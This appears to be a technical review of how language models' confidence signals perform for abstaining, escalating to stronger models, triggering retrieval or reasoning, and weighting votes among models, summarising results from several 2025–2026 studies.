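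Inline solving defeats the purpose of routing. Suppose a question takes 2,000 tokens to solve and a router asks three models how confident they are. If each solves the question inline, the system uses 6,000 tokens on the ratings and another 2,000 when the chosen model answers. Sending the question straight to any one of the models would have taken 2,000. Since all three models have already solved the question, the system would do better to keep their answers and choose among them with after-the-fact confidence.

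Podolak and Verma describe a similar problem for stated confidence in general. People use it because it is cheap, but in their tests it was barely informative when the model used only about 15 tokens per question. Confidence stated after about 200 tokens of reasoning was better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but for the same money an operator could have sampled ten short answers and got 0.88. The reasoning did also raise accuracy from 37% to 55%.

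A rating from an inline attempt may also describe a different attempt from the one that produces the final answer. Suppose a model gets a question right six times out of ten. It solves the question inline, correctly judges whether it succeeded, and replies "yes" or "no". If the system then discards that attempt and makes a separate call for the answer, the model starts again and has a 60% chance of success whichever reply it gave.

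A model can't complete a long task in its chain of thought, so an agent that must run commands, read the results and correct its mistakes can only guess at most of what it will meet. Accurate confidence on short problems is therefore weak evidence of accurate forecasts on long tasks. On the long programming tasks that Barkan and colleagues used, reasoning models predicted their success no better than the other models did.

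### Checking whether a model solved the question first

Many researchers rely on an instruction to keep the model from solving the question before it states its confidence. The in-advance prompt in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tells the model "Do not solve it at all", and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence-only prompt with a similar ban. An instruction doesn't guarantee that the model complies, especially when its chain of thought is hidden. Kale's prompt invites the model to think briefly first, which leaves more room for it to start solving the question, because planning a solution differs little from starting one.

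Barkan and colleagues used a firmer control by setting the reasoning to zero and accepting only a number. With an open model, researchers can also close the chain of thought before it begins, as Yoon and colleagues did for their results without one. But these methods prevent only written attempts. Podolak and Verma's model still got 51% of the factual questions and 27% of the mathematics questions right with no reasoning tokens, so the network can compute some answers internally. On easy questions, a confidence stated without reasoning may still depend on an answer the model has in effect already found.

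To test how much a model's stated confidence depends on solving the question first, developers can ask for confidence on the same questions with reasoning on and off. If the AUROC drops sharply when reasoning is off, much of the signal came from attempting the question. The confidence may still be useful after the attempt, but developers shouldn't present it as a forecast.

When reasoning can't be switched off, the simplest check is to compare the number of tokens a model uses to state its confidence with the number it uses to answer the question. If the two are similar, the model is probably solving the question both times. Length alone can mislead, though. A long chain of thought may mostly restate one answer, as in the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, and a short one can still solve a factual question, because the answer takes only a few words.

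The content of the reply is better evidence of whether the model solved the question. If the developer can read the reasoning, software can search it for the answer the model later gives. This catches factual answers that Moran and Whiting's program would miss, but it works poorly for answers such as "yes" or "B", which can appear by coincidence. The developer can calculate the AUROC separately for replies that contain the answer and replies that don't. A higher AUROC in the first group suggests inline solving is improving the score, although the questions in the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

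The remaining option is to test forecasts on tasks that are too long to solve in thought. The conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues used come close. The model worked on them for weeks with web searches, numerical computation and many copies running in parallel, which no chain of thought before a forecast could match. Even so, it solved two of them while preparing the list. The length needed depends on the model, and it increases as models improve. Researchers can check whether tasks are long enough by giving the model only the tokens and tools it had when forecasting and counting how many tasks it completes.

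## Using confidence to abstain or to call a stronger model

Inline solving is not a problem for abstention or escalation, because both happen after the first model has answered. They compare one model's confidence with a threshold, and they work if answers with confidence above the threshold are right often enough.

### Coverage, risk and the threshold rule

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If confidence is uninformative, the system answers fewer questions but makes errors at the same rate.

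How much coverage to give up depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a score with one adjustable number, *t*, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*, and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*.

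Answering is therefore better than abstaining exactly when *p* is above *t*. The prompt described earlier, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts two for a wrong one, uses the same rule with *t* = 2/3 and every score multiplied by three. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should decline to classify.

Suppose *t* = 0.75, so that the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, and the cheap model gets 70 of 100 questions right.

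| Policy | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Coverage | Selective risk | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% | −0.05 |
| Withhold 20 answers at random | 56 | 24 | 80% | 30% | −0.04 |
| Withhold 15 wrong and 5 right answers | 65 | 15 | 80% | 18.75% | +0.05 |
| Withhold all 30 wrong answers | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0% | +0.175 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | 0 |

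The score per question equals coverage × (accuracy of the returned answers − *t*). With *t* = 0.75, a system outscores one that never answers only if more than 75% of its returned answers are right. If a system's score is negative, withholding answers at random brings it slightly closer to zero, but only because the system answers less often and its answers lose points on average.

### Overconfidence and the nominal threshold

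The rule refers to the true chance of being right, and an overconfident model states a higher chance than that. Suppose the model in the example states 95% confidence on 80 questions, of which it gets 65 right, and 85% on the other 20, of which it gets 5 right. With the threshold at its nominal value of 75%, the system returns every answer and scores −0.05. By testing the model on questions with known answers, the operator would find that answers given with 95% confidence are right about 81% of the time, and those given with 85% confidence are right 25% of the time. Raising the threshold to 90%, without changing the model's stated confidence, withholds the second group and brings the score to +0.05.

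Terven and colleagues tested such thresholds on Qwen3-14B, an open model. It answered 2,000 trivia questions, and they recorded the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether each answer was correct. This is a token probability rather than a stated confidence, but the threshold works the same way. They applied nominal thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, first to the raw probabilities and then to probabilities recalibrated on 500 other trivia questions. They also trained a copy of the model as a checker on 8,000 graded answers. The table averages coverage and score over the two thresholds and pools the errors.

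| Questions | Confidence signal | Coverage | Selective risk | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Raw probability of "True" | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| TriviaQA | Recalibrated probability of "True" | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Raw probability of "True" | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| NQ-Open | Recalibrated probability of "True" | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
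| NQ-Open | Trained checker | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the raw and recalibrated probabilities rank the answers identically (AUROC 0.779), so the change from a loss to a gain comes entirely from where the cut-off falls. But at the stricter threshold of 0.85, the recalibrated filter returned only two of the 2,000 answers. Recalibration can show an operator that a signal almost never identifies answers that are 85% likely to be right, but it can't make the signal identify more of them. Because the checker ranked the answers better (AUROC 0.852), it returned 20.9% of them at that threshold.

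None of this carried over to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Terven and colleagues kept the adjustments they had fitted on trivia, and all three filters scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Strict grading explains part of the loss. A reviewer found that the software had marked some right answers wrong because their wording differed from the answer key. After the grades on the reviewed answers were corrected, the checker still scored slightly below zero.

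A change of language can have a similar effect. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) set a separate threshold for each language to keep selective risk at or below 5% on a set of short requests. With the model gpt-6-luna, the system could handle 80% of the English requests, 14 percentage points more than in the average language. On a harder task, two of 15 languages had a threshold that kept the risk to 10%, and none had one that kept it to 5%. Before promising an error rate, an operator should check that some threshold achieves it.

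### Self-checking on two benchmarks

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested how well a model's check of its own answer works for deciding when to abstain. It used five small open models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). Like Terven and colleagues, Phalod used the probability of "True" as the self-check score. He compared it with two scores that need no second call, the probability of the chosen option averaged per token and the probability of the whole option. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the best self-checker.

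| Benchmark | Signal | AUROC | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Per-token probability | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Whole-option probability | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Per-token probability | 0.593 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
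| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 0.667 | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Whole-option probability | 0.742 | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On the science questions, self-checking turned an almost useless ranking into a good one. If a 10% error rate was acceptable, the model could answer 46% of the questions instead of 1%. Self-checking helped much less on TruthfulQA, where whole-option probability did better without the extra call. For two of the other models, it made the ranking there worse. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones.

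Misconceptions may explain the difference. A model that has learned a popular error from its training data will choose the wrong option and then judge it correct, whereas a reasoning mistake on a science question may be easier to notice when the model checks its answer. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

The table also shows why an operator shouldn't choose a signal by AUROC alone. On ARC-Challenge, self-checking had a much higher AUROC than whole-option probability but a higher risk at 80% coverage. This is likely because whole-option probability also selects the answer, and it seems to select the right one more often. At high coverage, better answers can reduce risk more than better ranking does.

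### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" instead of using a confidence threshold. The two approaches are hard to compare because no threshold controls how many questions the trained model answers. One model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a lower error rate on the questions it answers, but the second might do as well on its most confident 5%.

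Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compared the two approaches at equal coverage, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For each trained model, they moved the threshold on the original model until it answered the same share of questions. They then split the difference in risk into how many more questions the trained model gets right and how well it chooses which answers to withhold. They measured the second part as the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%, in the example with 100 questions.

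The strongest training method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. On average, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Without any training, a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers agree in meaning, reached 84.6%, compared with only 59.5% for a threshold on average token probability. TruthRL still had a lower risk than semantic entropy (26.9% against 31.3%) because its training had also taught the model to answer more questions correctly.

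Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly, and used a threshold on a probe to decide when to abstain. At the same coverage as TruthRL, the average risk was 26.0%. Two other methods that train models to abstain did worse than applying a semantic-entropy threshold to the untrained model.

Thresholds also let the operator control how often the model answers. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, whereas raising a threshold takes effect immediately. The study did not test stated confidence, but it shows that a threshold on a strong signal can match abstention training at choosing which answers to withhold. The result for average token probability shows how much worse a threshold on a weak signal performs.

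### Leaving the threshold to the model

Another option is to state the threshold in the prompt and let the model apply it. This works only if the model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

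Confidence recorded in the first round predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, calibrated token probability had about ten times the effect on abstention that question difficulty had. Stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did. This result fits Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit to an answer.

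To show that confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector that contrasted confident and unconfident answers. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. But the vector may contain more than confidence. The researchers sorted their examples by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the vector also reflects how close the model was to abstaining. Steering with such a vector would change the abstention rate even if the model didn't use a separate estimate of whether it was right.

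A model can also use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still gain little accuracy. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. With *t* = 0.75, it would still have scored slightly below zero.

Models follow instructed thresholds only loosely. In the same study, GPT-4o abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. With the threshold set at 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when its confidence was 80%. Gemma 3 hardly abstained under GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes another study, RiskEval, in which abstention barely changed with the stated penalty for errors. Applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved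 their scores. In practice, it is better to ask the model for its confidence and have software compare that number with the threshold.

### What escalation adds

Escalation pays only if the larger model does better on the questions it receives and the savings cover the cost of running both models. If the small model costs *s* per question, the large one costs *L*, and the system escalates a share *e*, the average cost is *s* + *eL*. This is cheaper than always using the large model when

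*e* < 1 − *s*/*L*.

Moslem and Kelleher's survey of routing and cascades cites the eight-method benchmark mentioned earlier, in which stated confidence was poorly aligned with correctness whether the model gave it with the answer or in response to a follow-up question. But the small models in that benchmark had at most 8 billion parameters. The survey also covers systems that got useful escalation decisions from self-assessment. AutoMix shows the small model worked examples of checking an answer, and its router can leave a question that looks unsolvable with the small model rather than pay for a call to the large model that would probably fail. Self-REF fine-tunes the small model to add a special token that marks its answer as confident or not.

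Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested newer small models at the online school Khan Academy. Each model read a student's conversation with a chatbot about a mathematics problem and judged whether the student had met a criterion, such as explaining a step correctly. It gave a brief reason, a verdict and then a confidence from 0 to 100. Burleigh compared 2,100 verdicts with the majority view of three expert raters. He measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If any confidence threshold for calling the large model kept kappa within 0.02 of that model's own, he chose the cheapest one that did.

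| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Different confidence values used | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Share escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, both models with escalation | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
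| Saving compared with the large model alone | 76% | 49% | 81% |

The Claude pair is the best evidence so far that stated confidence can guide escalation. Sending 7% of the verdicts to Opus closed about half of the gap in kappa between the two models. Sending a random 7% would have closed about 7% of it. Haiku alone cost $1.64 per thousand verdicts and Opus alone cost $9.49, so the combination cost about $2.30. The gap in kappa was already small, though, so some operators would simply use Haiku.

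The Gemini pair closed about 60% of the gap between its small and large models by escalating 13% of the verdicts, so even this crude confidence was much better than chance. Burleigh treats the pair as a failure because its kappa stayed significantly below the large model's. The main weakness of the confidence signal was that Flash-Lite reported only three values, so an operator who wanted to escalate a few more verdicts had almost no way to pick them. The chosen threshold, 99%, was already the highest Burleigh tried.

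Burleigh attributes the GPT pair's high escalation rate to the small model's underconfidence. This can't be the main reason, because he set the threshold on graded data. If all of GPT-5.4 nano's confidences had been ten points higher, the threshold would have been ten points higher too, and he would have escalated the same verdicts. Better explanations are that the small model's confidence ranks its verdicts less well and that the pair has a wider gap to close.

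The small models were less confident on verdicts that divided the human raters or took them longer. Their confidence followed difficulty that people shared, which was enough to make escalation useful. But the benefit was limited because verdicts that were hard for the small model were also hard for the large one. On the verdicts that Haiku escalated, using Opus raised kappa from 0.211 to 0.471, far below Opus's overall kappa of 0.819.

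### Paying for a search or a chain of thought

The same threshold can trigger other expensive steps. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) used it to decide when a model should look something up. For each of 3,000 questions, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave a provisional answer and stated their confidence in it. If a model's confidence was below the threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and asked the model again.

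This retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving, but it used 28.2% more tokens. The first call, which asked for the provisional answer and the confidence, used about half as many tokens as a call with passages, and the system then retrieved for 79% of questions. By the formula above, it would have saved tokens only if it had retrieved for about half of the questions or fewer.

The models searched often because their confidence thresholds were high. Tuning on separate questions set the thresholds at 100% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 90% for Claude, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini searched unless they stated 100% confidence. The stated confidences were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.43 to 0.53, and with an untuned threshold such as 75%, the models would have given many wrong answers without searching.

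Retrieving only when confidence was low gave an average answer quality of 0.483, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, against 0.467 for always retrieving. It also beat retrieving for the same number of randomly chosen questions in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the advantage over always retrieving can't come from confidence. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 retrieved for 98.8% of questions and still scored 0.034 higher than when it always retrieved. Skipping retrieval on the other 1.2% could have added at most 0.012, so the rest must come from other differences between the runs. The AUROC for using low confidence to predict that retrieval would improve the answer is a cleaner measure. It was 0.628, which is informative but modest.

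Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, used a model's confidence in a quick answer to decide whether the same model should reason at length. They chose each confidence threshold using a tenth of the questions, aiming to keep accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning.

| Model | Still reasoned, using stated confidence | Still reasoned, using the best other signal | Best other signal | Questions the quick answer got wrong |
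|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 68% | Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 74% | Probability of "True" | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 91% | Probability of "True" | 42% |

The last column gives the share of questions on which an ideal system would have reasoned. Stated confidence saved practically nothing. The best alternative differed between models. The gap between the two most likely tokens worked best for GPT-OSS-20B but saved nothing for either Qwen model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results make it hard to recommend any one signal for general use.

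### When stated confidence is good enough

Stated confidence is good enough for abstention if the accepted answers are right more often than *t* requires and the system still answers enough questions for the operator. It is good enough for escalation if the combined system beats each model used alone, once cost is included. Burleigh's Claude pair meets the second test if the operator values the extra agreement at 60 or 70 cents per thousand verdicts. Both tests require graded questions from the intended task and language, and the operator should choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure its results on another.

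The number of graded questions needed depends on the promised error rate. If 200 returned answers include 20 errors, the measured error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Even 60 returned answers with no errors show only that the error rate is probably below 5%, so promising a much lower rate requires more graded questions.

It is also worth checking whether another signal does better at the same coverage.

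| Signal | Extra cost per question | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Almost none | Access to token probabilities |
| Probability of "True" | One short call | Access to token probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Usually 10 to 20 more answers | Only the model's text |
| Probe | Almost none | The model's activations and graded answers |
| Trained checker | One short call | A model to fine-tune and graded answers |

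Where token probabilities are available, they are the first thing to try, because they are nearly free and stated confidence often doesn't improve on them enough to justify its extra cost. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a multilingual model, Aya-13B, that abstained less accurately with stated confidence than with token probability on questions in low-resource languages. When a commercial model's token probabilities are unavailable, the main alternative to stated confidence is agreement among sampled answers. Sampling makes little sense for escalation if ten more answers from the small model cost more than one from the large model, but it may be worth the money for abstention when errors are expensive.

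A probe or a trained checker suits an operator with an open model, thousands of graded answers and a steady stream of similar questions. The similarity matters because, in the results on NQ-Open, when the questions changed, even the checker, the best signal in that study, did worse than never answering.

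## Using confidence to choose between models and weight their votes

Routing and vote weighting compare confidence scores from different models, so an overconfident model can win with an answer that is less likely to be right. In Zhou and colleagues' auction, the raw scores behind the bids were too high by an average of about 22 points for one model and 36 for another.

Correcting the scale of models' confidence doesn't help a system choose between them if that confidence depends only on how hard a question looks. Moran and Whiting found that confidence contained almost no information specific to the model itself beyond that.

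### The best weights for independent voters

There is a known best rule for the simplest kind of vote, in which a question has two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and the voters' errors are independent. A voter who is right with probability *p* should have a weight of

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and the answer with the larger total weight wins. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, trace the rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. It works because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms does the same thing. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right less often than that gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it names.

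Suppose model A is right 60% of the time but always states 95% confidence, while models B and C are each right 75% of the time and state 75% confidence.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Stated confidence | Weight from accuracy | Weight from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 0.41 | 2.94 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| C | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

When A disagrees with both of the other models, weighting by stated confidence gives A's answer 2.94 against their combined 2.20, so A's answer is chosen. But A is right in only one such case in seven. The chance that A is right and the other two are wrong is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0375, while the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.225.

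Because A's vote outweighs the other two combined, A decides every question, and the system is right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote would be right 79% of the time. Weights based on actual accuracy would also give 79%, since A's weight of 0.41 matters only when B and C disagree, and a majority vote follows A then too. If A really were right 95% of the time, following it would give 95%, compared with 92% for a majority vote. In this example, trusting A's stated confidence instead of taking a majority vote adds 3 percentage points of accuracy if A is right 95% of the time, but loses 19 if A is right only 60% of the time.

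Log-odds weights also rise steeply near the top of the scale, where most of the models' stated confidences fall. One model at 99% has a weight of 4.60 and outvotes two at 90%, whose combined weight is 4.39. A model at 100% has an infinite weight, so an operator has to cap the values. Adding up the raw confidences avoids this problem, but then a model that states 95% can't outvote two that state 50% each, so the weights hardly ever change the result of a vote among three models.

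### When models make the same mistakes

The rule assumes independent errors, but language models' errors are far from independent. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time, B is right 75% of the time, and C is a copy of B. Their weights are 1.39, 1.10 and 1.10, so B and C together outvote A, even though C's vote adds no information. Without C, A would win by 1.39 to 1.10, and A is right in 57% of its disagreements with B.

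*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) measured this overlap in 12 models that judged whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. It treated each error as the result of a hidden, normally distributed score falling below a threshold, much as Moran and Whiting treated yes/no confidence. The average correlation between models' hidden scores was 0.55, with values of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

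Correlated errors limit what voting can achieve. If every model has accuracy *α* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, then even with an unlimited number of models the error rate can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For models with 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the limit is about 18%. Three models with the same accuracy and independent errors would do better, with an error rate of 15.6%.

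The gains on the medical questions were small. The best group of five models that Turkmen and colleagues found had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of about 17%.

The limit applies to any rule that uses only the models' answers. Confidence could in principle lower the limit, but this again requires a self-specific signal, because it works only if the few models that are right on a commonly missed question are much more confident than the many that are wrong.

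### Votes among repeated samples of one model

The votes can also all come from one model. In a method called self-consistency, the system samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, added a confidence score to each sample. After each answer the model rates it, and the answer gets the weight

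*w*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ / *T*),

where *c*ᵢ is the confidence in sample *i*. The researchers tuned *T* on questions with known answers. A large *T* makes the weights nearly equal, as in a plain vote, while a very small one lets the most confident sample decide alone.

Weighting votes by confidence could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. An unweighted vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten samples would be enough.

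A vote among one model's answers requires less of the confidence ratings than a vote among several models. All the ratings come from the same model, so general overconfidence doesn't favour one answer over another, and the ratings don't have to show whether this model is better than another. But the right answer to a question does need a higher rating than a wrong answer to the same question, which Taubenfeld and colleagues call within-question discrimination. They measure it as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

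A confidence signal can be excellent by the usual measures and still not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In one paper's example, a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It gives every answer 95% confidence if the question is easy and 5% if it is hard. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, and if half the questions are easy, its AUROC over all answers is also 0.95, so it would be very good for deciding when to abstain. But all the answers to any one question have the same confidence, so it can't help choose between them.

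The researchers tested four signals on nine open models and four benchmarks covering mathematics, academic subjects and general reasoning. The calibration errors below were measured after rescaling.

| Confidence signal | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Plain samples needed to match 10 weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 | 0.2% |
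| Stated, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| Probability of "1" when rating the answer 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 | 1.1% |

The best-calibrated signal, a stated 0 or 1, was the least useful for voting. Calibration isn't necessarily harmful, though, because the signal in the last row was both better calibrated and more useful than the 0–100 rating. Ranking the four signals by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness, but four signals are a small sample.

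The paper's headline saving of over 40% comes from the last row, which requires token probabilities. With confidence stated from 0 to 100, the saving was 30%. Accuracy improved only slightly (a relative gain of 0.4% would take a model from 70% to about 70.3%), so the main benefit is needing fewer samples. Each rating adds only about 20 tokens of prompt and one or a few tokens of output to a response that is often hundreds of tokens long.

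To see what the confidence ratings depended on, two people read 90 responses and looked for signs of poor reasoning, without knowing the model's confidence or the correct answer. They found such signs in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Skipped calculations and final answers that were not among the options were both linked to low confidence.

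A small study from August 2026 found a larger gain. Zhang and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models, also had gpt-4.1-nano answer each question from eight classification tasks 16 times. When every answer counted equally, the vote was right 73.1% of the time. When the model also chose one of three confidence levels, and each answer counted as 3, 2 or 1 votes accordingly, accuracy was 75.3%. Weighting each answer by a confidence score from 0 to 10 instead gave 78.3%.

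The plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the three votes counted different sets of answers, and part of the gain could come from the change of prompt. That is less likely because removing the confidence request didn't change accuracy in the same paper's main experiments, though those used other models. An unweighted vote on the answers from the 0–10 prompt would have settled the question. The researchers present the result only as an illustration.

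### Votes among different models

In October 2026, Stan and Napoletano published a test in which a council of three models, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, voted on whether claims were true or false. The council judged each of 1,500 claims three times. Its members stated about 83% confidence on average, but the council was right only 73% of the time.

| How the council decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
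| Plain vote | 73.4% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 73.2% |
| Most reliable member alone | 74.4% |
| Vote weighted by tested reliability | 75.1% |

Weighting votes by stated confidence did no better than a plain vote, but this may be weaker evidence of the confidence's quality than it seems. If the researchers added up raw confidences, as their description suggests, one model could hardly ever outvote two, so both methods would nearly always choose the same answer. Log-odds weights would have let confident models win more often, but with the risk shown in the three-model example.

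The results also show that the members' errors overlapped. Individually, the three models were right roughly 74%, 68% and 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 78% of the time, but it was right less often than the best member alone.

The researchers tested each member's reliability on questions with known answers, and about 25 questions were enough. The resulting weights beat a plain vote by 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4). They were not clearly better than following the most reliable member, since the interval for that difference ran from −0.4 to 1.6 points.

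Weights based on test questions mattered much more when the researchers told two of the three members to argue for wrong answers. The accuracy of a plain vote on the claims fell to 37%. These two members' reliability on the test questions was only about 0.2, so their weights became negative and the council's accuracy recovered to 73%. Stated confidence is unlikely to have the same effect, because a negative weight would require a confidence below 50%, and a model arguing for a wrong answer is unlikely to state one that low.

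In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (July 2026) had each model give a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. They set aside a fifth of the questions in each subject and used them to score each model by the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the right answer. They then turned the scores into weights and used them to average the models' probabilities on the remaining questions.

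The logarithm penalises confident mistakes. Suppose two models each get nine out of ten four-option questions right. The first always assigns 90% probability to its chosen answer, the second always assigns 99%, and both split the remainder evenly among the other options. The first model then gets about 1.16 times the weight of the second.

| Panel and benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote | Plain average of stated probabilities | Average weighted by tested reliability |
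|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models, MMLU | 93.75% | 94.19% | 93.86% | 94.04% |
| Three similar models, MMLU-Pro | 87.77% | 86.99% | 86.02% | 88.03% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.50% | 92.27% | 92.10% | 94.27% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 87.97% | 84.22% | 83.81% | 87.78% |

The plain average column shows the effect of stated confidence alone, because a model that gives its answer 99% pulls the average further than one that gives 60%. The plain average did worse than a majority vote in all four comparisons. Using the models' probabilities made the vote slightly worse until the researchers accounted for how reliable each model had been.

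When the models were similar, weighting votes by tested reliability made almost no difference on MMLU, scoring 94.04% compared with 94.19% for a majority vote. In the mixed panel, where weaker models could otherwise outvote the strongest, weighting raised accuracy by 2 to 3.6 points. Most of that gain came from undoing errors the weaker models had introduced. The weighted panels scored between 0.2 points below and 0.8 points above the best single model, and they required answers from three or seven models instead of one.

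Another way to deal with different scales is to have one model rate every answer. *RACER* (2026) does this because models' ratings of themselves may not be comparable. The scores then share a scale, but they no longer include information available only to the answering model. Other studies have found little such information, so the benefit of a shared scale probably outweighs the loss when the rating model is strong.

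### Choosing a model before any has answered

A router that chooses a model in advance avoids generating several answers. The possible gain is considerable even within one family of models. *DiSRouter* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest was right 85% of the time across seven benchmarks. Smaller models got some questions right that the largest got wrong, so an ideal router would have reached 93%, at about a third of the cost.

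Most routers that choose a model before any answer exists do so without asking the models anything. According to Moslem and Kelleher, they usually learn from the models' past results or from people's preferences between their answers, while methods based on confidence usually act after a model has answered. One router in their survey, UniRoute, groups sample questions by similarity of meaning and measures each model's error rate in each group. For each new question, it finds the nearest group and picks the model with the lowest error rate there, after adjusting for cost. An operator can add a new model by testing it on the same sample questions.

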